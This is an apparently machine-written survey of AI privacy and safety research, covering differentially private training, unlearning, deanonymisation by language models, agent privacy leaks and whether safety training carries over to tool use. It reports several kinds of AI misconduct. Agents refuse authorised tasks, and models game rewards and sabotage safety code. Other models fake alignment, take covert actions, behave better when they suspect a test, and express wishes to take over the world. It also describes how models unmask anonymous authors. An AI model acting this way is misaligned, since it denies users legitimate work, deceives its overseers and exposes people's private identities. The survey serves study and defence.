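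The probability of a one-in-a-million outcome could then rise to about 2%. If $\delta$ is not zero, it also grows by a factor of about 12,800. These are upper limits, and the real leak may be much smaller, but the proven privacy guarantee is now weak.

A developer can fix this by treating everything about one person as a single record, or by setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 so that ten records add up to 1. The first option is practical for a hospital that files its records by patient, but on the open web nobody knows which pages concern the same person, or how many there are. The guarantee also doesn't cover what other people's records reveal about you, so removing your own page does little to protect your address if a colleague's blog gives it.

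### What private training costs

The noise becomes a bigger problem as models grow. Its length is about $\sigma C$ times the square root of the number of parameters, or roughly $31{,}600\,\sigma C$ for a billion parameters, while each record contributes at most $C$. Much of the noise is in directions that hardly matter, but developers still need very large batches for the signal to stand out.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how the performance of privately trained models depends on computing power and the level of privacy in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer who needs privacy should train a much smaller model, on much larger batches, than one who doesn't. This makes private training a poor match for an industry that makes much of its progress by building larger models.

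Google applied these laws to *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained entirely with differential privacy on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2. Google reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$, with a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. On standard benchmarks, the model performs roughly like ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. A secret that appears in only one sequence has strong protection. For someone who appears in ten sequences, the limit is a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so the guarantee gives them no protection in practice.

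Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes much less computation. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details in pretraining. Performance can also suffer. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments, differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when most of the gains from fine-tuning were lost.

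There are some reasons to expect privacy protections to reduce performance less in the future. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that in two simplified language-learning tasks, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy need not slow the rate at which errors shrink as data grows. That suggests the performance loss is not inevitable. But a private model could improve at the same rate as an ordinary one and still need far more data to perform as well, so the proof doesn't show that private models can soon match ordinary ones.

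*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* questions whether developers need to protect the parameters, since users of a deployed model normally see only its outputs. It proposes adding noise when the model generates text, with the amount depending on how much the outputs of a group of models differ. This might help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but not once someone published or stole the parameters.

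### Unlearning and the right to deletion

European data protection law gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. An organisation can easily delete a row from a database, but a trained model doesn't store a person's data as a separate record that can be deleted. Unlearning methods aim to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

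The clean way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2019) reduced the computation needed by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. This is practical for small classifiers that vote on an answer. But a leading language model depends on learning from all of its data together, so developers instead adjust the finished model, for example by training it to give the unwanted text a low probability.

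Researchers still test unlearning methods by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed data. For the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues (2024) wrote facts about 200 invented authors, trained models on them, and used unlearning methods to remove the facts about some of the authors. Because the models could not have learned these facts elsewhere, testers can compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the removed facts. This comparison shows whether the two models give similar answers, but the unlearned model can do so while still storing the facts.

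A tougher test is to retrain the model lightly and see whether the content returns. A quick return does not by itself prove that the old content was still there, because capable models also learn new material quickly. Nguyen and colleagues' largest one-layer model could store a completely new string after a single exposure.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set. For information from pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The unlearning methods had evidently left most of the information in the parameters and only made it harder to reach. Xu and colleagues likewise describe unlearning and other fixes applied after training as useful additions to protection during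 pretraining, but not as a replacement for it.

If users can only send prompts to a company's server, hiding a fact in the model may be enough to stop casual requests for it. But anyone can retrain an openly available model to recover the fact.

### Hazardous knowledge and data filtering

Researchers have also used unlearning, a privacy method, to remove knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They often test it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about such knowledge. Some methods bring a model's WMDP score close to guessing while leaving its general knowledge nearly intact. Unlearning is therefore useful against more dangerous failures, but it still has its main weakness, which is that the removed knowledge is easy to recover. Deeb and Roger were themselves concerned with hazardous knowledge, where easy recovery matters more because the attacker may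 be determined and well funded.

If the data is filtered before training, the model never learns the material, so it doesn't have to be removed later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters after software had removed text related to biological threats from the data. The models' other abilities did not suffer noticeably. The models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods tested for comparison could withstand.

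Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so it can't be used to meet a deletion request that arrives afterwards. It also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool can find such material itself. More capable models might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science left in the training data. The experiment used only one fairly small model size, so there is no evidence yet on how quickly that would reduce the benefit of filtering.

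Personal data is harder to filter out of training data than information about dangerous biology. A program can recognise an email address by its format, but it can't easily detect that an anonymous post about a rare illness in a small town identifies someone. Even if a filter removed every private detail, a capable model might be able to infer those details from the public ones that remain.

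## Privacy: what models infer and disclose

A language model can work out where people live, or even who they are, from text outside its training data, so stopping it from reproducing that data doesn't prevent this. Removing names from a text used to be reasonable protection because combining the remaining clues took skill and time, but it now stops a smaller share of identifications than it did with older models. An assistant can also violate privacy by giving the wrong person information that it holds for a good reason. Stronger models tend to follow explicit privacy instructions better, but limits enforced by ordinary software are more dependable.

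### Personal details in ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether nine models could infer details such as age, income and place of birth from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example, a writer complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre. Across all the details, GPT-4's first guess matched the human labellers' answer 85.5% of the time. Within the Llama 2 family, the match rate rose from 51% for the smallest model to 66% for the largest.

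The researchers then used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with no place names. The tool worked best where people had stated a detail outright. For those cases, accuracy across the details tested fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, but at the middle level of difficulty it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. (For the hardest cases it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages imply just 13 cases and a difference of one.)

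Refusals gave little protection. Models from Meta and OpenAI refused none of the requests. Google's refused 10.7%, many apparently because the comments mentioned subjects such as domestic violence.

### Naming the person behind an account

A few correct guesses about someone can be enough to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models could find a person's name or a matching account. Precision is the share of the attack's answers that were right, and recall is the share of all the people in the test whom it identified correctly.

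| Task | People | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Hacker News users, with web search | 338 | 90% | 67% |
| Name scientists from interview transcripts, with web search | 33 | 82% | 27% |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 99% | 45% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier and later comments | 5,000 | 99% | about 33% |

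An older method that doesn't use language models had a recall of 0.1% on the LinkedIn task at the same precision. The web searches cost between $1 and $4 per person. Recall was much higher for people who had written more. On the film forums, at 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The Hacker News users had all linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed those links for the test. People who try to stay anonymous probably reveal less, so recall would be lower for them. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better. Even so, precision would fall if most accounts had no match to find:

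$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi (T + W) + (1-\pi) F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of accounts that have a match among the candidates. The attack matches a share $T$ of those accounts correctly and a share $W$ wrongly, and it offers a match for a share $F$ of the accounts that have none. With invented values of 45% for $T$ and 0.5% for both $W$ and $F$, precision is 99% if every account has a match, but only 47% if one in a hundred does.

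Lermen and colleagues report that, when comparing earlier and later Reddit comments, a simpler version of their attack keeps 90% precision at about 9% recall even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. That would require $F$ to be about one in a million or less. They tested 5,000 accounts without a match, so the result amounts to finding no false matches among them. Zero in 5,000 is also compatible with an $F$ of 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. The attack clearly works on a short list of plausible candidates, but its reliability across a whole website is much less certain.

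Some models can now name a text's author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

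A model's ability to identify an author from their writing depends heavily on how much of that person's writing it has probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by unknown authors. Longer reasoning partly makes up for limited exposure. It raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit users the model had rated as only a little familiar. Deduplicating the training data would still leave a person's writing style in it, and deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models.

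### Why redaction and pseudonyms weaken

Redaction removes particular kinds of detail, so it protects people only as long as the attacker can't identify them by combining what remains. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, in which the attacker has to find one user among 1,000. Given eight slightly inaccurate ratings, the original method and GPT-5 both succeeded about 99% of the time. Given only two, the original method found 56% to 60% of users and GPT-5 found 79%, but Claude 4.5 found only 53%. The original attack took specialists to design, while the models needed only general instructions in plain language.

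In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) compared attackers of different strength on the same texts. They generated interview transcripts based on public information about 822 real people and gave models a web search tool. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then applied several protections to 143 transcripts that at least one model had cracked. Every attacker faced the same transcripts with and without each protection, so this is close to a controlled test of transfer. The last three columns give the share of identifications that each protection prevented, calculated from the reported success rates:

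| Attacker | Identified without protection | Names masked | Masked and paraphrased | False details added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 37% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 85% | 19% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95% | 17% | 32% | 51% |

All three protections still reduce identifications, but each prevents a smaller share of them with the newer models. Part of the decline comes from reasoning. With reasoning off, masking and paraphrasing prevented 45% of GPT-5.6 Terra's identifications, about the same share as for GPT-5 Mini.

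False details were the most effective defense, although several reasoning models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make the text less accurate and may lead an attacker to name an innocent person. Removing web search doesn't fully prevent identification either, because three openly available models identified 15% to 28% of all 822 people without it.

These people had described themselves publicly, so they were easier to find than most. Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. That figure is more realistic for an ordinary collection of interviews, though it leaves out any correct identifications they couldn't verify. It also reflects only the attackers available in 2026, and the transcripts will stay online for later ones.

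### Language models as anonymisers

Language models can also rewrite a text to hide its author. One common method, which *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to carry out, alternates between inferring personal details from the text and editing it to remove whatever gave them away. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared anonymisers on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had already cracked. They also measured how much information useful to researchers survived:

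| Protection | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and similar details masked | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite after a simple request | 12 of 53 | 18 of 53 | 87.0% |
| Repeated attack and rewriting | 11 of 53 | 12 of 53 | 66.3% |
| AURA, best version for information kept | 2 of 53 | 7 of 53 | 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 of 53 | 0 of 53 | 0.0% |

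AURA, the paper's own method, first uses a model with web search to find which details could identify a particular person, then rewrites only the risky passages. Checking for unusual details seems to explain most of its privacy advantage, since versions limited to eight standard attributes did worse.

The results suggest that good anonymisers can still protect text against somewhat newer attackers. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, rewrote the transcripts in the third row, and GPT-5.4-mini broke the anonymity of only one more transcript than GPT-5.1 did. A newer anonymiser may also do better. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.5-27B in the eight-attribute version of AURA, total identifications by three attackers fell from 32 to 18. But the counts are small, and a better anonymiser can't protect texts that have already been published.

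Differential privacy would protect against later attackers too, but here the strictest setting destroyed all the useful information. The loosest setting kept 59.3% of it, but its $\varepsilon$ of 140 per token is too high to provide a real guarantee. Attackers still identified up to 10 of the 53 people.

### Private information in the wrong setting

An agent that manages someone's affairs needs private information and can't keep all of it secret. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which may be appropriate to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer.

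Suppose a user asks an agent to book an appointment with a heart specialist and move a work meeting that clashes with it. The agent finds a letter in the user's mailbox diagnosing her with heart failure. It sends the diagnosis to the specialist's office, which needs it to arrange the right appointment. Then it tells the user's manager that the user can't attend Thursday's meeting because of her heart failure. Both messages disclose the diagnosis, but the manager only needed to know that the user was unavailable. A filter that blocked the diagnosis everywhere would have prevented this leak, but it would also have kept the specialist's office from getting the information it needed for the booking.

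Researchers have built several tests on this idea. ConfAIde (2023) tests how models reason about whether a flow of information is appropriate, and PrivacyLens (2024) measures what agents leak while carrying out ordinary tasks. Later tests include AgentDAM, for agents that use websites, and CIMemories, for assistants that remember earlier conversations.

*CI-Work* (2026) tested nine leading models as office agents with access to both essential and sensitive information. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Both models date from early 2025, so general progress is unlikely to explain the gap. When agents passed on more of the essential information, they also tended to leak more sensitive information, with a correlation of 0.40. A low leak rate therefore means little unless the agent also passed on the essential information, since an agent can avoid leaks by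 sending nothing.

### Leaks in the reasoning

A reasoning model may leave private data out of its final answer but still include it in its reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models more cautious in their final answers but put more private data into the reasoning. Wu and colleagues saw the same difference between answers and reasoning when they tested longer reasoning against attacks.

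*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports how often models disclosed protected records about other people. Turning on reasoning cut leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but the model exposed a record in either its reasoning or its answer in 65% of replies. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them once the reasoning was included. The rate was 3% for the larger of two Gemma 4 models and 16% for the smaller. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

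How much harm this does depends on who can read the reasoning, which may end up in logs even if users never see it.

### Whether stronger models disclose less

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Wen and Li, who also told the models in their experiment not to identify anyone. The instruction had little effect on GPT-4.1 Mini, whose success rate at identifying people fell only from 42.0% to 38.5%. The rate fell from 95.1% to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, and from 96.5% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning seems to matter as much as the model's generation. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell from 84.6% to 11.2% with high reasoning, but only from 61.5% to 58.0% with minimal reasoning. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, which still named the right person half the time.

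These results resemble Ganguli and colleagues' finding that larger models respond better to a request to avoid bias. They also have a similar weakness, because the instruction changed the agents' answers more than their other behaviour. When models withheld the name, they had already retrieved it in 37% of cases, and in 58% they still described the person in revealing detail. One model returned an empty answer after putting the person's real name into two search queries, which disclosed the name to the search provider.

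A capable agent may identify people without being asked to. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 named the right individual in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis task. A privacy instruction suppressed this, but the agents then did worse at the task.

So stronger models seem to disclose less in their final answers when the prompt states the rule and the model can reason about it. There is little evidence that they reliably recognise unstated norms. Even if models disclose less per task, users can end up worse off if they delegate many more tasks.

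### Limits that don't rely on the model's judgement

Privacy instructions work only if the model interprets them correctly in each new case. Training on norms, the approach behind *PrivacyAlign* (2026), has the same limitation. Training could help in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but a model can still misjudge an unfamiliar workplace or culture. Neither method restrains an attacker who runs an openly available model, since the attacker can leave out the instruction and train away the refusals.

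Data minimisation means giving an agent only the information its task requires. In the hospital example, one agent could read the letter and book the specialist, while another could move the meeting with access only to free and busy times. The second agent couldn't reveal the diagnosis, even if it misjudged the situation or someone manipulated it. Access limits enforce similar restrictions through software that checks each request for data. Information flow control, which *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies to agents, goes further by tracking where information came from and blocking it from recipients who shouldn't have it. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites can also make mass identification harder by limiting bulk downloads of users' posts.

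These limits should transfer well to more capable models because the software enforces them whatever the model does. But someone has to decide in advance what each task needs, which is hard for a general-purpose agent. If a model makes that decision, privacy depends on its judgement again. The limits also control only the information that someone thought to restrict. If the second agent could see the calendar entry's title and told the manager that the user would be at the cardiology clinic, the manager could probably guess the diagnosis even though the agent had not disclosed it.

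## Safety training: whether learned conduct carries over

An instruction to avoid bias or keep a diagnosis private works only if the model has learned to follow such instructions. It learns this mostly in safety training, which comes after the main training run and teaches refusals, values or rules of conduct. Conduct learned in conversation carries over only partly to tool use, although more varied training can narrow the gap. Misconduct can also spread beyond the single fault a model was trained on, sometimes after a few thousand examples.

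### Two explanations for the failures

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed competing objectives as one of two reasons why models still comply with some harmful requests after safety training. Training rewards a model for predicting text, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

The other is mismatched generalisation, which occurs when safety training covers fewer kinds of task than the training that gave the model its abilities. For example, developers might teach a model to refuse when someone in a chat asks for a threatening letter. If the model has also learned to fill in web forms, but none of its safety examples involves a form, it may type a threat into a form even though it would refuse to write the same threat in the chat.

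More varied safety examples should help with mismatched generalisation, but they don't remove a conflict between objectives. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem, because scale leaves the conflict in place and may widen the mismatch if abilities grow faster than safety training does. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their evidence comes from 2023 models, and scale can also help: larger models responded better to requests to avoid bias. Whether the mismatch grows depends on what developers add to safety training as well as on model size.

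### From chatbot to agent

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, tested whether safety training carries over from chatbots to agents that operate a web browser. They gave the agents 100 harmful tasks, each matched with a similar request for a chatbot. In one pair, the chatbot had to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the agent had to write one to a particular address. When the requests were not disguised, GPT-4o attempted 12% of them as a chatbot and 74% as an agent.

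Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 did much better, attempting only 11% and 10% of the tasks. Their safe behavior also declined the least when the models moved from chat to browser.

The researchers also looked for the part of the agent set-up that caused the change. Giving the models tools in an ordinary chat made little difference. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request also made little difference, except for Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that developers had covered tool calls in safety training but not the full agent setting, with its long record of pages and past actions. Some agents wrote that they couldn't help and then carried on with the task, so a tester who looked only for an apology would have wrongly counted these responses as refusals.

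*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, such as finding a passport forger and placing an order, that each require two to eight simulated tools. Without any jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the tasks, GPT-4o 48.9% and Mistral Large 2 1.1%. The paper says these rates may mean that safety training doesn't fully transfer to agents. The rates alone can't establish that, because a model that refuses almost nothing as an agent may not refuse much in chat either.

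A short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate to 82.6% and Mistral Large 2's to 32.7%. GPT-4o could evidently recognise that many of the tasks it had been carrying out were harmful. Its safety training seems to have taught it the rule that it should refuse harmful requests, but not to apply that rule consistently in this setting.

### The same question with newer models

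Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, compared eleven models that accept images. The harmful requests came with a picture, for example a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming, reading text, labelling objects and running code. All eleven failed to refuse more often with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The results for seven of them were:

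| Model | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 |

These gaps are far smaller than GPT-4o's 62 points in the browser test, but the tests are too different for that to show progress. Here the models use tools only to examine a picture, and the harmful result is still a written answer. Comparing successive models from the same developer is fairer. The gap hardly changed between the two Claude models or the two Gemini models, but it clearly widened between the two Kimi models. Kimi K2.6 was much safer than its predecessor without tools, but most of that improvement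 disappeared when it used them.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the harmful request among the tool results, which they call context dilution. On requests that a model had refused without tools, it failed more often when it made more tool calls. That pattern is weak evidence, because a model that refuses at once has no reason to call a tool. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures in every model, by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool results seems to matter little, since models failed about 34% of the time whether their zoom tool worked or returned the original picture.

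Researchers have also measured harmful actions directly. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the violation rate rose from 0% in text-only use to as much as 85% with tools. The 0% is limited evidence of safety because a model without tools can't carry out a forbidden operation.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided this problem by checking whether a model refused the request in chat and then whether it made an unsafe tool call for a matching request. They used 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Fixed rules decided which calls were unsafe, such as a call that lacked a required approval. The last column below follows from the reported rates:

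| Model | Unsafe calls after refusing in chat | Unsafe calls after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 14% |

The middle column would contain only zeros if refusals carried over perfectly, and the two columns would match if refusals in chat didn't predict later actions at all. Llama falls about halfway between these cases, while Qwen's refusals in chat were a poor guide to its actions. The gap doesn't follow model size. Command R's low figures are misleading because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

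These are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to leading models. The wording within each pair also differed, since only the tool version named particular tools. Still, Gupta and colleagues found a possible cause. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

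An agent that does nothing is safe but not useful, so *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also tested tasks that look risky but that the user has authorised. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Its refusals carried over to agent tasks much better than its judgement about when to refuse.

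### Narrow training with broad effects

Safety training can fail to carry over from chat to tool use, yet training a model on one narrow fault can change its conduct in many other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

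Training on the same kind of insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the examples asked for the code for a security class. The broad misalignment seems to have depended on the apparent deception in the other examples, not just on the code.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original study found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found broad but uneven effects in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that the training acts on tendencies the model already has.

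Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, a control that most safety comparisons lack. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. Given the opening words "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek model trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun, while the copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship.

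Larger models tended to lose more alignment after further training, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop. That figure is based on thirteen models, and the size used for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters found a negative correlation that wasn't statistically significant. The models that were best aligned at the start also lost the most, so behaving well before further training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well afterwards.

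Stopping the training earlier helped. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before misalignment became detectable. Stopping early takes little effort and doesn't require access to a model's internals, but developers need a test that detects the misconduct to know when to stop. A test that finds no significant difference on 240 prompts could also miss a small change that matters when millions of people use the model.

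### When safety training fixes only the chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the task properly. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

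The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well on chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone. The experiment is a clearer case of mismatched generalisation than the comparisons between commercial chatbots and agents, because the researchers knew what the safety training had covered.

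The researchers found three effective remedies. One was to prevent the cheating. Another was to use a wider variety of situations in safety training, and its success supports the view that the chat-style training failed because it was too narrow. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This fits the security-class result, where an innocent explanation for the insecure code also stopped misconduct from spreading.

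Inoculation may not fully remove unwanted behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of the unwanted behaviour back.

It's also unclear how long repairs last when developers keep training a model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes mitigations that AI systems developed for ten known failures, but acknowledges that it didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks. This omission matters because Anthropic's model picked up its misconduct in that kind of training.

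### Training against covert actions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) describes training meant to prevent scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, taught two OpenAI reasoning models a written set of rules against deception and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. The researchers then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

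The tests covered 26 kinds of evaluation that differed substantially from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. By the measure $R(s)$, the training removed about 97% of failures in both models, though some serious misconduct remained. This reduction is strong evidence that the rules carried over to new situations, but two models from one developer are too few to show a trend with capability.

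The result is hard to interpret mainly because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In experiments that changed this reasoning, awareness of a test reduced covert actions, and lack of awareness increased them. The training may therefore have taught the models partly to follow the rules and partly to notice tests.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness it would take to explain everything. Suppose the training had no effect on o3 when it believed a situation was real, so that it still acted covertly 13% of the time, and that it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test. If $a$ is the share of tests it recognised, then

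$$0.13\,(1-a) = 0.004$$

which gives $a \approx 0.97$. The model would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests. This seems unlikely if models usually mention such suspicions, but nobody knows how often they recognise a test without writing it down. A mixture of real improvement and test recognition is more plausible, and the published rates can't separate the two.

### Teaching a model that knows more than its teacher

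All this training assumes that someone can recognise good conduct. People may not be able to judge a million lines of complicated code, for example, so they could reward code that only looks safe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built an experiment around this problem by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
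2. Train a much stronger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The share of the gap that the strong model recovers is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak performance}}$$

PGR stands for performance gap recovered. If the weak model gets 60% right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%, then PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$. A score of 0 means the strong model trained on the weak model's labels did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

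Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels almost always outperform the weaker model. On language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. This is probably because GPT-4 could already do the task and needed the labels mainly to identify which task to do.

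Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the strong student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method assumes that the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the teacher, so it would be risky for a model that had confidently learned the wrong values.

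The results were worst on the task closest to safety training, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Stronger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. Training in several smaller steps, with models of intermediate size as teachers, helped with chess but not with predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

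The experiment's results may even be too optimistic. The strong models were trained on human writing that showed these tasks done well, whereas a superhuman model would need to use knowledge that no text demonstrates. Such a model might also imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. And the formula requires correct answers, which people wouldn't have for a task beyond their abilities.

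Later work has done more to clarify these limits than to remove them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds showing that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train too long on the teacher's labels. The second condition matches the original experiments, where students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their teachers' mistakes.

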